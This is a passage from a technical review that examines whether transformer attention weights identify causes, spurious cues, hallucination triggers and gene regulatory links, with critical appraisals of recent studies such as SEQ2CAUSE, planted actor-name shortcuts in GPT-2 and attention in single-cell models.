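Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, propose a more direct link between attention and causation. A structural equation model writes each variable as a function of its direct causes plus its own independent noise. In the linear case, with direct effects in a matrix $G$ and noise $u$,

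$$x = Gx + u \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = (I-G)^{-1}u$$

An attention head's output, $AV$, has the same form. Rohekar and colleagues match the weights $A$ with $(I-G)^{-1}$ and the values $V$ with the noise, and conclude that attention estimates a structural equation model for each input.

Even if this is right, the weights do not show which causes are direct. Suppose an infection raises fever with strength 0.5, and fever raises the chance of a hospital visit with strength 0.5. In the solved equations, the visit depends on the infection's noise term with strength 0.25, although the infection affects the visit only through the fever. A large entry in $A$ could be a direct effect or the sum of many indirect ones. Rohekar and colleagues therefore calculate partial correlations between the items' representations in the last attention layer instead of reading causes directly from the weights. They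 pass these correlations to a standard causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden common causes.

The argument is weak where it matches attention to a causal model. Every weighted average has the form $AV$, so the resemblance alone is not evidence that a trained model has learned causal effects. The noise terms must be independent, but the values in a late layer mix information from many events. Causal effects can also be negative, as when a vaccine prevents an illness, but softmax weights cannot be. Allowing for hidden causes helps only if the correlations inside the model match those in the world. Rohekar and colleagues demonstrated the method on sentiment classification and product recommendation, which have no known causal graph to check against. The method may be useful for studying how a model relates its inputs, but it has not been shown to identify causes in the world.

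### Extracting causes from a trained predictor

A recent proposal drops attention altogether. The BMW researcher Hugo Math (2026), in *SEQ2CAUSE*, takes a trained next-event model and measures how much each past event changes its predictions. For an event $e$ with preceding history $h$ and a later target $T$, the basic quantity is the average of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(T\mid e, h)\,\|\,P(T\mid h)\right)$$

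over histories that the model generates itself. The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical. To test for a direct effect across several steps, the method randomises the events in between. It draws an arrow from $e$ to $T$ if the average exceeds a threshold.

On synthetic sequences with 1,000 event types, SEQ2CAUSE recovered the causal graphs of individual sequences with an F1 score of 91%. Attention weights reached 50%, and two standard attribution methods reached 60% and 67%. The attention weights came from a BERT model and the attribution methods used a Llama model, so some of the gap may come from the models rather than the use of attention. On vehicle fault codes, with 29,100 event types and 474 kinds of failure, SEQ2CAUSE scored 46% for single vehicles and 57% across the whole dataset. Experts supplied the reference answers, some of which are incomplete, so the true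 scores may be higher.

Math claims that any good next-event model is "for free, a causal discovery engine", because better prediction reduces the error in the estimated dependence. This holds only if no common cause is hidden, as the paper assumes. In the cough example, a perfect predictor would yield a strong estimated dependence of pneumonia on cough, and more training data would only make that estimate more certain. The worst-case guarantee is also very loose. With an excess prediction error of 0.05 nats (a unit of information), it allows the estimated dependence to be wrong by about 1.14 nats, although the dependence can never exceed 0.69 nats for a yes-or-no target. Math argues that the error relevant to any single test is much smaller than the model's overall error. The synthetic results suggest that the method works better than this guarantee implies.

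### Conditions that the tests leave out

The successes with planted graphs come from data in which every cause is on record. Such data leave out several complications, of which hidden common causes are the most serious. In *Resilient Concurrent Causal Discovery for Topological Event Sequences*, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe others found in alarm logs from telephone networks. Some alarms never reach the log, several may go off at once and act together, and a fault in one device can trigger alarms in its neighbours, so the sequences are not independent. They report that earlier methods almost always assume complete sequences. Their own method hides random events during training so that the model learns to handle gaps. This is sensible when events are lost at random, but the gaps in medical records are often not random.

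Another problem is that the synthetic tasks with numbered steps always put the parent at a fixed position or a fixed number of steps back. In a patient's record, one extra billing code moves every earlier event a step further away without changing what caused what. The models in the graph-recovery proofs are also tiny and have nothing to learn except the planted structure. A model trained on real records may instead learn a spurious cue that is easier to pick up, or a pattern that holds in only some of the populations in its data.

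Developers can address part of this by testing attention on data that resemble their own but have a known causal graph. They could take real event times and frequencies, generate event types from the graph, and train the same design they intend to use. They would then delete one common cause from the records, remove some events in a way that depends on the patient, and train again. If attention identifies the direct causes in the complete data but shifts to other events once the common cause is gone, developers cannot use a heat map from the real model to distinguish causes from other effects of those causes.

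## Finding attention to spurious cues

Nobody has the true causal graph for a real dataset, but people who know how the data came about can often name inputs that should not affect the answer. Radiographers know that some scanners stamp a hospital code in the corner of every X-ray, and doctors know that a blood test at 4 am usually means a very sick patient. Testing whether a model relies on one such cue is much easier than recovering every cause, and the attention weights can then be judged against the result.

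### A procedure for testing a cue

1. List the suspected cues. Good candidates are traces of how people collected the data, such as hospital codes, test times and record lengths, as well as names and anything else that goes with the outcome but has no plausible effect on it.
2. Swap or plant each cue. Swapping changes the cue in existing inputs and leaves the rest alone, for example by moving a blood test from 4 am to 4 pm. Planting adds an artificial cue to the training data and trains a new model on it.
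3. Compare accuracy on inputs where the cue goes with its usual outcome and on inputs where it goes with the opposite outcome.
4. Locate the heads that carry the effect. Replace each head's output with its output on the swapped input, and measure how far the prediction moves.

Swapping the cue tests the model in use, while planting a cue tests the detection method, because the analyst knows which cue the method should find. An ordinary test set from the same source cannot replace a test with the cue reversed, because the cue still predicts the right answer in that set.

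### Actor names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) followed these steps with planted actor names. They shortened IMDb reviews to two sentences and arbitrarily chose a "Good" and a "Bad" actor, such as Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. They put the Good actor's name into some positive training reviews and the Bad actor's name into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. In the main setting, the planted names appeared in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The test set had about 10,000 reviews, each in three versions. The accuracies below are averages over four models, each with a different pair of actors.

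| Test reviews | Original name | Good actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Accuracy averages 92.1% when the cue holds, that is, when positive reviews contain the Good actor and negative reviews the Bad actor. When the names are reversed, accuracy averages 43.9%, which is below chance and 33 points lower than the 77.0% with the original names. This effect would have gone unnoticed on an ordinary test set. If the planted names were as rare there as in training and always matched the sentiment, they would raise overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

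The effect varied widely between actors. With the Good actor's name, accuracy on negative reviews ranged from 16% to 56% across the four models. When the planted names were rarer, at 0.1% of the training reviews, the Good actor's name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points for two of the pairs and by less than 1 point for the other two. Anyone who plants a cue should therefore try several versions of it. At the same frequency, even names that matched the sentiment only 80% of the time lowered accuracy by 4 points when reversed.

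#### Where the model processes the names

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible. They ran the model on a positive review containing the Bad actor's name, then again with that name replaced by a random one of the same length and gender. They then repeated the first run with one component's output taken from the second, and measured how much the difference between the two labels' scores changed.

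A few heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect, especially head 2 in layer 11. This head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed harder towards a label. No feed-forward layer had much direct effect, but several, especially the first, affected what the late heads read. The likely mechanism is that early feed-forward layers look up what the model has learned about the name and store it at the name's position, and the late heads then carry it to the final position, where the model chooses a label.

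To test this route, the researchers ran reviews with a random name and patched in the Bad actor's signals along it. This reproduced 57% of the Bad actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the route carries much of the effect but not all of it. Disabling the late heads cut the average accuracy loss from reversed names from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy with the original names by less than 1 point. However, the Good actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points.

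Eshuijs and colleagues describe the heads as making a decision before the model has processed the whole review. That is true of the information at the name's position, where the causal mask hides later words. But the late heads act at the final position, where the whole review is available, so the model is giving an early signal too much influence rather than deciding early.

#### Turning the heads into a detector

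The researchers then built a scoring method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), on these findings. It selects the set $\mathcal{H}$ of heads whose outputs strongly favour one label, and gives the word at position $i$ the score

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}} a^h_i\,\big(f^h(x_i)\cdot u\big)$$

Here $a^h_i$ is the attention from the final position, $f^h(x_i)$ is the value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix, and $u$ is the direction that separates the two labels. HTA uses how far the vector points towards a label, whereas norm-based analysis uses its length. A comma with a large attention weight but no effect on the sentiment therefore scores zero.

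They compared HTA with integrated gradients and with LIME, which hides random sets of words many times and fits a simple model to the results. Each method scored the name in 1,000 positive reviews, once with the Bad actor and once with a random name. HTA and LIME ranked planted names above random ones about equally well, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold when nobody knows the cue in advance. It also needs only one run of the model per review, while LIME needs a thousand or more. On reviews without planted names, HTA picked out the rating "4/10", a natural shortcut that the other two methods mostly missed.

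Attention revealed the spurious cue in this study. The late heads concentrated on the planted name, and intervention confirmed that the predictions depended on those heads. The attention weights were therefore reasonably faithful, and the fault lay in what the model had learned. The comparison somewhat favours HTA, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after studying the same kind of cue in the same model. When the names appeared in 0.03% of training reviews or fewer, the most important head no longer distinguished them from random names. This failure is small because the model hardly relied on the names at 0.03%, where the Good actor lowered performance on negative reviews by less than 2 points.

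### Heads that attend to a cue without a measurable effect

A head can also attend to a suspicious input without any clear effect on the output. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a transformer that treats an image as a sequence of patches. In 62% of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave the top left corner, where hospitals often stamp text, more than twice as much attention as the centre. When they painted over the text with matching texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those images and stayed the same in the others.

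They then disabled this head in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest disease. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the images with heavy corner attention and 5.2% of the rest. Disabling three heads raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model must also store the text elsewhere. That is possible, but the results fit equally well if the diagnosis never depended on the text. They chose the two extra heads for their concentrated attention, not for attending to the corner, and identified the main head in a model trained on ordinary photographs. They did not test whether painting over the text changes the diagnoses, which would show whether the model uses the text through other heads or the head is harmless.

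Suspected cues can also be hard to separate from one another. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited a method for finding heads responsible for social bias. The method involves asking language models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. The heads' bias scores had a correlation of −0.95 with a measure based only on the length of the answers, but this was not because the method had found heads for short answers. When Alam asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores among the brief answers.

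Even then, the scores could not be tied to bias. The method counts an answer as unfair if it picks a group, and in 59 of 60 brief answers, the unfair label coincided with any mention of a group. The heads may be responding to the group's name rather than to bias, and only answers that name a group fairly could show which.

In Alam's ablation tests, removing random heads from the same layers as the suspected heads led to unfairness rates anywhere from 64% to 100%, so a comparison with a single random set would mean little. Removing the suspected sets did not reduce unfairness in any valid test. Removing one set appeared to lower the rate by 13 points, but 31% of that model's answers had become impossible to classify. Analysts should compare suspected heads with many random sets from the same layers and check that the model still works after the removal.

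### When the cue is a group of inputs

The planted names were easy to list as suspected cues because each was a single item. Sometimes only a combination of inputs predicts the outcome. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements of language models, to such combinations. In one example, a model completes a text about a successful singer from New York who never watched *The Lion King*. It names Elton John, who wrote songs for the film but was not born in New York. The words "Lion" and "King" and the beginning "El" together trigger the rest of the name and outweigh the stated birthplace.

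A subsequence is any set of tokens from a text in their original order, with or without gaps. Sun and colleagues measure the association between an input subsequence $\tilde{s}$ and an output subsequence $\tilde{o}$ as

$$\Psi(\tilde{o},\tilde{s}) = \log\frac{P(\tilde{o}\text{ in the output}\mid \tilde{s}\text{ in the input})}{P(\tilde{o}\text{ in the output})}$$

Suppose "Elton John" appears in 1% of outputs overall, in 2% when the input contains "King", and in 30% when it contains "Lion", "King" and "El". The association is $\log 2 \approx 0.7$ for "King" alone and $\log 30 \approx 3.4$ for the group. A group becomes a spurious cue when its association with a wrong answer is stronger than the relevant inputs' association with the right answer.

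Common groups have an advantage in training. In a simplified model, Sun and colleagues show that the training signal for a group is at most proportional to how often the group occurs multiplied by the model's current prediction error after it. For a group in 1% of texts with an error of 0.1, this product is 0.001. For a group in 0.001% of texts with an error of 0.9, it is about 100 times smaller, so the model may never learn the rare but correct association. Their account of how associations combine is less secure because it adds them up as if groups occurred independently. This cannot be strictly true, since every text that contains "Lion King" also contains "King".

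Attention maps can easily miss such a group. They weight each position separately, and in later layers a large weight on "El" may reflect information from all three tokens. A map also covers only one input, so it cannot show whether the same error returns when the surrounding text changes, which is the evidence for a trigger.

Sun and colleagues therefore search for triggers across many altered versions of a prompt. They replace random tokens with similar ones, record how often the hallucination returns, and build each trigger one token at a time, keeping the 20 best candidates at each step. To test the result, they keep half of the original tokens, fill in the rest in four different ways, and count how often the same hallucination appears.

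| Method for choosing the tokens | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Olmo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| LIME | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Gradient-based Shapley values | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| Search for subsequences | 46.5% | 42.5% |

Some of this advantage comes from the design of the comparison, because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, and the other methods were designed to explain one input at a time. Olmo's public training data provide better evidence, since the rate at which a trigger reproduced a hallucination correlated at 0.72 with how often the two occurred together in those data.

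For event histories, an analyst can test a suspected pair by swapping both events separately and together. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for a patient with neither a chest scan nor a weekend admission, 10% with either alone, and 40% with both. The joint effect is

$$0.40 - 0.10 - 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.30$$

The interaction would be zero if each event added to the risk separately. Here the entire increase comes from the combination, perhaps because weekend scans are mostly emergencies.

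### When training favours the relevant input

Two theoretical results describe conditions under which ordinary training leads attention to the relevant inputs rather than misleading ones. One covers random errors in the labels, and the other covers cues that are effects of the outcome.

#### Benign overfitting

A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training data. The overfitting is benign if the model still does well on new data. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, prove that benign overfitting can happen within attention. They study a single attention layer followed by a fixed output layer that already points in roughly the right direction for each class, so training can only change which tokens the model selects.

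Each input has one relevant token with a strong signal for the true class. A few others carry weak signals, including one confusing token whose signal points to the wrong class, and the rest are noise. A small share of the training labels are wrong at random. The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\|\mu\|$ is the strength of the signal, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise in each entry, and $d$ is the number of entries in a token's vector. The proof also assumes that $d$ is very large compared with the number of training examples $n$, that the number of tokens stays fixed, and that attention starts out nearly uniform.

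If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much larger than $1/n$, the model selects the relevant token in every example and ignores the wrong labels. If it is much smaller than $1/n$, but not too small, the model fits all the labels by attending to the confusing token in mislabelled examples and to the relevant token in correctly labelled ones. It still selects the relevant token on new data. If the signal is weaker still, noise dominates and the model generalises poorly.

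Sakamoto and Sato illustrated the three cases with 20 training examples, a fifth of them mislabelled, and $\sigma = 1$:

| Signal strength | Entries per token | SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 80% | 100% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 100% | 87% |

The 80% in the top row is a good sign, because the share of labels the model "missed" equals the share that were wrong. The middle row is the benign case, even though its SNR² of 0.2 is above $1/n = 0.05$. The theorem describes how the boundaries scale and doesn't give exact cut-offs for a small dataset.

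A strange heat map for a training example may therefore only show how the model memorised a wrong label, so analysts should inspect maps for new examples. They should also wait until training has finished, because in the benign case the model fits its training data long before it learns to select the relevant token reliably. However, the theorem does not rule out attention to a systematic cue. Unlike random noise, an actor's name that always accompanies positive reviews helps predict the label, so learning it reduces the training loss.

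#### Correlation crowding-out

In *Strong Correlations Induce Cause Only Predictions in Transformer Training*, Zhang, Zhang and Fang (2026) study systematic spurious cues by analysing a simplified transformer trained on data from a minimal causal chain, where these cues are effects of the outcome. For example, a record used to predict pneumonia might contain both its causes and the antibiotics that doctors prescribed for it. The main assumption, the dominant-coordinate condition, is that the causal features are so strongly correlated that one causal direction dominates learning.

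Under this condition, they prove that gradient descent converges to a predictor that relies almost entirely on the causes and generalises. The weights along the dominant causal direction grow quickly while the others stay small, which they call "occupation". The attention scores then favour the causes and suppress the effects, which they call "crowding-out". They also observe this process in experiments with images and text.

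Correlation could lead a model to learn the causes earlier, because gradient descent in simple linear models learns directions with high variance first. If ten features are independent and each has a variance of 1, no direction has a variance above 1, but if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, their shared direction has a variance of $1 + 9 \times 0.9 = 9.1$.

That algebra is not specific to causes, though. If the hospital, the scanner and the hour of the test all vary together, these spurious cues could get the same head start. Spurious cues can also easily survive ordinary training. In the actor-name example, a name in 0.3% of the training reviews was enough to override the rest of the text. Developers cannot assume that their data meet the condition, so they still need to reverse the suspected cues and measure accuracy.

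### When accuracy cannot distinguish two rules

If two cues always agree in training, the only way to learn which one a model follows is to reverse one of them at test time. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, studied this with documents that contain conflicting facts. For example, a document might place a patient in ward 3 three times and then in ward 5 once, with other facts in between, and the model is then asked for the patient's current ward. The right answer is the most recent value. The training documents repeated every old value and gave the new one only once, so the right answer was also always the rarest value.

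To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the values ran 3, 5, 5, 5 instead of 3, 3, 3, 5. The most recent value is still 5, but the rarest is now 3. They recorded the share of documents in which this edit moved the model's prediction towards the old value, as would be expected if the model preferred rare values. They trained small transformers of 26 million parameters in 25 settings that varied the number of repetitions and the distance between the last update and the question, with three random seeds per setting.

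All 75 models reached at least 99.9% accuracy on documents like those in training, but they responded very differently to the edit. In one setting, the share was 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98 for the three seeds. In 13 of the 25 settings, the seeds differed by more than 0.3. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so the outcome depended on random differences between runs.

An attention map could not have shown which rule the model follows on the original documents. Both rules select the same value there, so a large weight on "5" is consistent with either one.

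The models also changed their methods during training. Many began with a positional shortcut, copying the value at a fixed distance from the end. When the question came at one of three equally likely distances after the update, this shortcut could be right at most a third of the time, and accuracy stayed close to that limit until the models learned to look up the right patient. In 32 of the 75 runs, the edit test applied just before this change strongly suggested that the models relied on repeated values, although they were not yet comparing values. The test was misleading for even longer in one run. That run was fully accurate by step 5,000, but its share stayed between 0.23 and 0.36 until step 10,000, then rose to 0.86 by step 12,000 with no change in accuracy.

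The time when models stopped using the shortcut was much more consistent. With three repetitions of the old value, it took about 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average, depending on the seed. With twelve, it took about 400 in the two seeds with a clear measurement. Liao and Liang conclude that the data determine when a mechanism appears but not which one. That is slightly too strong, because the average share also rose from 0.48 with three repetitions to 0.96 with twelve. The data seem to affect which mechanism is likely to appear, though they don't determine it for any one model.

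A developer who wants a model to follow recency therefore has to include training documents in which the most recent value is not the rarest. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) proves for a simple transformer that variety in the training sequences can also discourage positional shortcuts. A developer who cannot change the data should repeat the swap test on several seeds and late checkpoints, and again on the exact model they deploy.

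## Checking attention across mixed populations

Training on varied sequences can help a model learn a general rule, because variety weakens shortcuts that uniform sequences would reinforce. After training, however, averaging attention over different groups can hide a pattern that exists in only one of them. A developer may therefore want to train on varied data but plot a separate attention heat map for each group.

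### Varied training data and positional shortcuts

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* uses a trigger-and-copy task to measure how much variety a model needs. Each sequence contains the same trigger token twice, and after the second trigger the model has to repeat the token that followed the first. In each training sequence, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another $\ell$ come between the copied token and the second trigger. With $\ell = 3$, the triggers are at positions 4 and 9, and the token to copy is at position 5.

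Two rules solve this task. The general rule is to find the earlier trigger and copy what came after it, as an induction head does. The positional shortcut is to copy whatever is halfway along the sequence. On a training sequence, a model using either rule attends to position 5, so a heat map cannot show which rule it uses. Moving the first trigger to position 2 distinguishes the rules, because the right answer is then at position 3 but the shortcut still copies position 5.

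The researchers trained models on mixtures of lengths. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with length $\ell$, their measure of variety is the max-sum ratio:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

A low ratio means high variety. If every sequence has $\ell = 3$, the ratio is 1. If lengths 3 to 8 are equally common, it is $\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/4 + \dots + 1/8} \approx 0.27$.

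The ratio compares how strongly training reinforces the two rules. Only sequences with $\ell = 3$ reinforce the link from position 9 to position 5, but sequences of every length reinforce the general rule. Shorter sequences count for more because attention starts out uniform, so each position in them gets a larger share and a stronger training signal. The model has to learn the general rule separately for each of the $n$ possible trigger tokens, so each trigger gets only $1/n$ of the reinforcement.

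The paper proves that if the ratio $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/n$, the model learns the general rule and copies correctly at any spacing. Above a second threshold of the same order, the model fails on some spacings. Using longer sequences lowers $R$ far more efficiently than widening the range of lengths. When all lengths in the range are equally common, a range starting at 1 must extend to 12,367 to bring $R$ down to 0.1, while a range starting at 10 only needs to extend to 26.

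To test the theory, the researchers trained one-layer models on different ranges of lengths between 3 and 15, then moved the first trigger to positions that broke the equal spacing. Accuracy rose as the range widened, and models with more triggers needed a wider range. The models also copied the halfway token, the error expected from the shortcut, less often. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but more gradually.

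The proof covers a very simple model that is trained with one large step for each of two matrices and receives the previous token as part of its input. The experiments tested only total sequence lengths that appeared in training, so the results cover new spacings but not longer contexts.

A bigger limitation is that the halfway rule was correct in every training sequence. Mixing the lengths weakened this shortcut only because the model had to store a separate link for each length. The researchers left relative position encodings to future work, and a model that could represent "halfway" as a single rule might keep the shortcut however much the lengths varied. Developers would do better to vary the spacing, so that the shortcut gives wrong answers during training.

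### How pooling dilutes attention

Averaging attention over groups can hide the rule a model has correctly learned for each group. Cell biology is a good place to study this problem because researchers can silence a gene and record which other genes respond. Transformers such as scGPT and Geneformer, trained on millions of cells, treat the genes in a cell as a sequence of tokens. Geneformer sorts the genes by activity, while scGPT combines each gene's name with its activity level. Biologists often average the attention between two genes over many cells and take a high average as a sign that one gene regulates the other.

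Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this practice in both models. A revised version with more controls appeared in a journal in July 2026 as *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*. Kendiukhov's formula for dilution is

$$\rho_{\text{pool}} \approx \frac{n_1}{N}\,\rho_1$$

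where $\rho_1$ is the score of a gene pair in the $n_1$ cells where the link exists, and $N$ is the total number of cells. Suppose a link between two genes has a score of 0.6 in 200 immune cells and zero in all other cells. Adding 800 kidney cells lowers its average to $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. A second gene pair with a score of 0.2 in every cell would now rank above it, although the first link is just as strong in immune cells as before.

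Dilution depends on the share of cells with the link, so collecting ten times as many cells in the same proportions would leave the average at 0.12. Pooling cells can also create correlations. If two genes are both more active in kidney cells than in immune cells, they correlate in the mixture even if they vary independently within each cell type.

### Larger samples and separate groups

Kendiukhov examined scGPT's attention on samples of 200, 1,000 and 3,000 kidney cells, with three model sizes and three random seeds. For each gene, he kept the 100 highest-scoring partners and compared them with TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links. The F1 score was lower with 1,000 cells than with 200 in all nine runs, and lower still with 3,000 cells in seven of them. Over the same range, average AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.93.

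Both results can be true because one measure depends only on which links rank in the top 100, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking. A known link that slips from 90th place to 110th drops out of the top 100 but hardly changes AUROC. One that climbs from 900th to 300th raises AUROC without reaching the top 100. An analyst who plans to follow up only the strongest links needs the top-100 measure, and one who cares about the whole ranking needs AUROC.

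The F1 scores were only around 0.0001, however. The data contained 51 known links among about 3.7 million possible pairs. With 100 partners for each of 1,930 genes, even a perfect ranking would score only about 0.0005, and a random one would be expected to include two or three of the known links. The fall in F1 therefore depends on very few links.

The cause of the fall is also uncertain. F1 was lower in samples with more cell types, as dilution predicts, but those samples were also larger. Kendiukhov separated the two factors in further experiments, where adding cell types to a sample of fixed size improved the recovery of known links. Those experiments used correlations instead of attention, so they cannot show whether mixed cell types caused the problem with attention.

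Kendiukhov's remedy, Cell-State Stratified Interpretability (CSSI), sorts the cells into groups with similar internal representations, scores each gene pair within each group, and usually keeps the highest score. In the example above, this would restore the immune-cell link to 0.6. However, keeping the highest score also inflates the scores of gene pairs that have no link. With seven equal groups, each group's estimate has about 2.6 times the standard error of the pooled one, and the highest of the seven will usually be above zero even when no link exists. Kendiukhov checked for this by assigning simulated cells to groups at random, which made the results worse.

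The study reports that CSSI improved the recovery of known links in brain cells by up to 1.85 times. This is weak evidence about attention, because the February supplement gives the same maximum for simulated cells, where F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.900, and the methods describe the scores within groups as correlations. The supplement also reports a test on Geneformer's actual attention in 497 brain cells. The largest gain in AUROC was 0.06, from 0.529 to 0.590 in layer 8, even with the best of several ways to combine the groups. Layer 13, which recovered known links best, did not improve. Reading attention within groups is sensible, but these results do not show that it helps much in practice.

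### Predicting the effect of silencing a gene

Databases of known links are incomplete, so Kendiukhov also used experiments that silence one gene at a time. For each silenced gene, the test ranks all the other genes by their attention score with it and checks whether the genes that responded rank highest. The table gives AUROC for K562, a leukaemia cell line, and RPE1, a retinal cell line. "Gene-level features" are a gene's variance across cells, its average activity, and how often it goes undetected.

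| Score used for the ranking | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the responding gene alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene-level features | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to these features | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Attention, compared only with similar genes | 0.609 | 0.568 |

In K562, attention did no better than a simple correlation. Variance did much better than either, although it gives a gene the same score whichever other gene the experimenters silence. Some genes fluctuate so much that they tend to respond to almost anything. A ranking can therefore score well without any information about which gene affects which.

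In RPE1, attention clearly outperformed correlation because it better tracked which genes respond easily. Adding attention to the gene-level features again made no practical difference, and when Kendiukhov compared each responding gene with five others of similar variance, activity and detection rate, attention's performance fell close to chance. Without these controls, its advantage over correlation would have looked like evidence of regulation.

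The contrast between the two cell lines also depends on choices in the analysis. The attention scores in the table come from layer 13 for K562 and layer 15 for RPE1. In K562, layer 15 scored 0.743, which is also higher than correlation. The set of genes in the ranking matters even more. For 418 of the silenced genes in RPE1, attention scored 0.024 below correlation when the ranking covered 3,309 genes, but 0.168 above it when the ranking covered the 2,000 most variable ones.

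Kendiukhov planted regulatory links in simulated cells to check that the test could detect a real effect. Adding pairwise scores raised AUROC by between 0.45 and 0.52. But the simulation made variance uninformative, so the scores were added to a weak baseline. The result shows that the test can detect a large effect, but not that it would detect a weak one when other features already reach an AUROC of 0.895.

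Attention may also contain information about regulation that does not help with this prediction. Silencing a gene that directly regulates another can have little visible effect because the cell compensates. The July version therefore tests the recovery of known links separately. For nine regulators with at least four known targets in the data, Geneformer's layer 13 ranked the targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.654, and all nine were above 0.5. In RPE1, the average was only 0.559 across 54 regulators, with wide variation. Attention seems to contain some information about regulation, but not enough to identify individual links reliably.

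### Removing the heads that looked regulatory

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known links, then removed the best ones and repeated the K562 test.

| Heads removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Best 5 | 0.704 |
| Best 10 | 0.704 |
| Best 20 | 0.703 |
| Best 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |

Removing the best heads caused no statistically significant changes, but removing 20 random heads caused a significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that look regulatory matter less than random ones.

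There are two reasons to doubt this. First, removing 50 random heads had no significant effect, so the result for 20 may depend on which heads were in the set. Second, the test may not have been able to detect the effect of the best heads. The baseline score of 0.704 is for attention in layer 13, which later layers cannot change. Removing every head in layer 14 left AUROC unchanged, as did removing the feed-forward networks in layers 13 to 15, which act after layer 13 has computed its attention. Recovery of known links peaked in layer 15, so many of the best heads were probably too late in the network to affect the score. Random heads are spread over all the layers, and the early ones can affect it.

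A later, more informative experiment with scGPT removed 20 attention heads at a time and measured how well the remaining heads recovered known links in three tissues. Removing the best heads lowered AUROC by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney cells and 0.101 in brain cells. Removing random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067, respectively. The differences between removing the best heads and removing random ones are smaller than the variation between random sets. The information appears to be spread over many heads, so a few heads with convincing attention maps do not make up a regulatory circuit.

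### A checklist for mixed data

Analysts can apply the same checks to other models before they interpret attention between two inputs as a relation between them:

1. Compare attention with trivial baselines. For event histories, these include how common each event is, how recently it occurred and how long the history is. Then add attention to the baselines and see whether the prediction improves. Simple baselines can be hard to beat even for whole models. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods, and none did better.
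2. Match the confounders. Compare each supposed link with absent links between similar inputs. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, show how much the choice of comparison matters. They used relevance propagation on a model of simulated cells and checked the scores against a small set of known links. The scores beat two kinds of random control, but not rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of links. They had found genes that respond strongly, not the direct targets of a particular gene.
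3. Stratify. Compute attention within each group as well as overall, and repeat the analysis with random groups of the same sizes. Mixed groups may explain a result in *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, a study of gene activity in blood. Genes with more attention tended to rank lower on other measures of importance, a moderate inverse relation (correlations down to −0.57), and several of the most attended genes tracked markers of many unrelated cell types.
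4. Repeat the test in another population, with the layer and the set of inputs fixed in advance. Even a different experiment on the same cells can change the result. When experimenters activated genes in K562 instead of silencing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65.
5. Ablate the heads that seem to matter, with random sets for comparison, as in Alam's audit. The outcome must come from a later point in the network than the heads, preferably from the model's final prediction.

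A method that passes the first four checks may still describe only associations, and the fifth concerns what the model uses.

### Differences between genes and time-ordered events

Averaging attention between two genes is fairly easy, because each gene appears at most once in a cell and all measurements come from the same moment. In an event history, the same diagnosis may appear ten times or not at all, and the gap between two diagnoses may be a week or ten years. Averaging over all gaps dilutes attention, just as averaging over cell types does. If the attention weight between two diagnoses is 0.4 when they occur less than a month apart and zero otherwise, and a tenth of the pairs are that close, the average is 0.04. Analysts should therefore group pairs of events by the time between them as well as by population.

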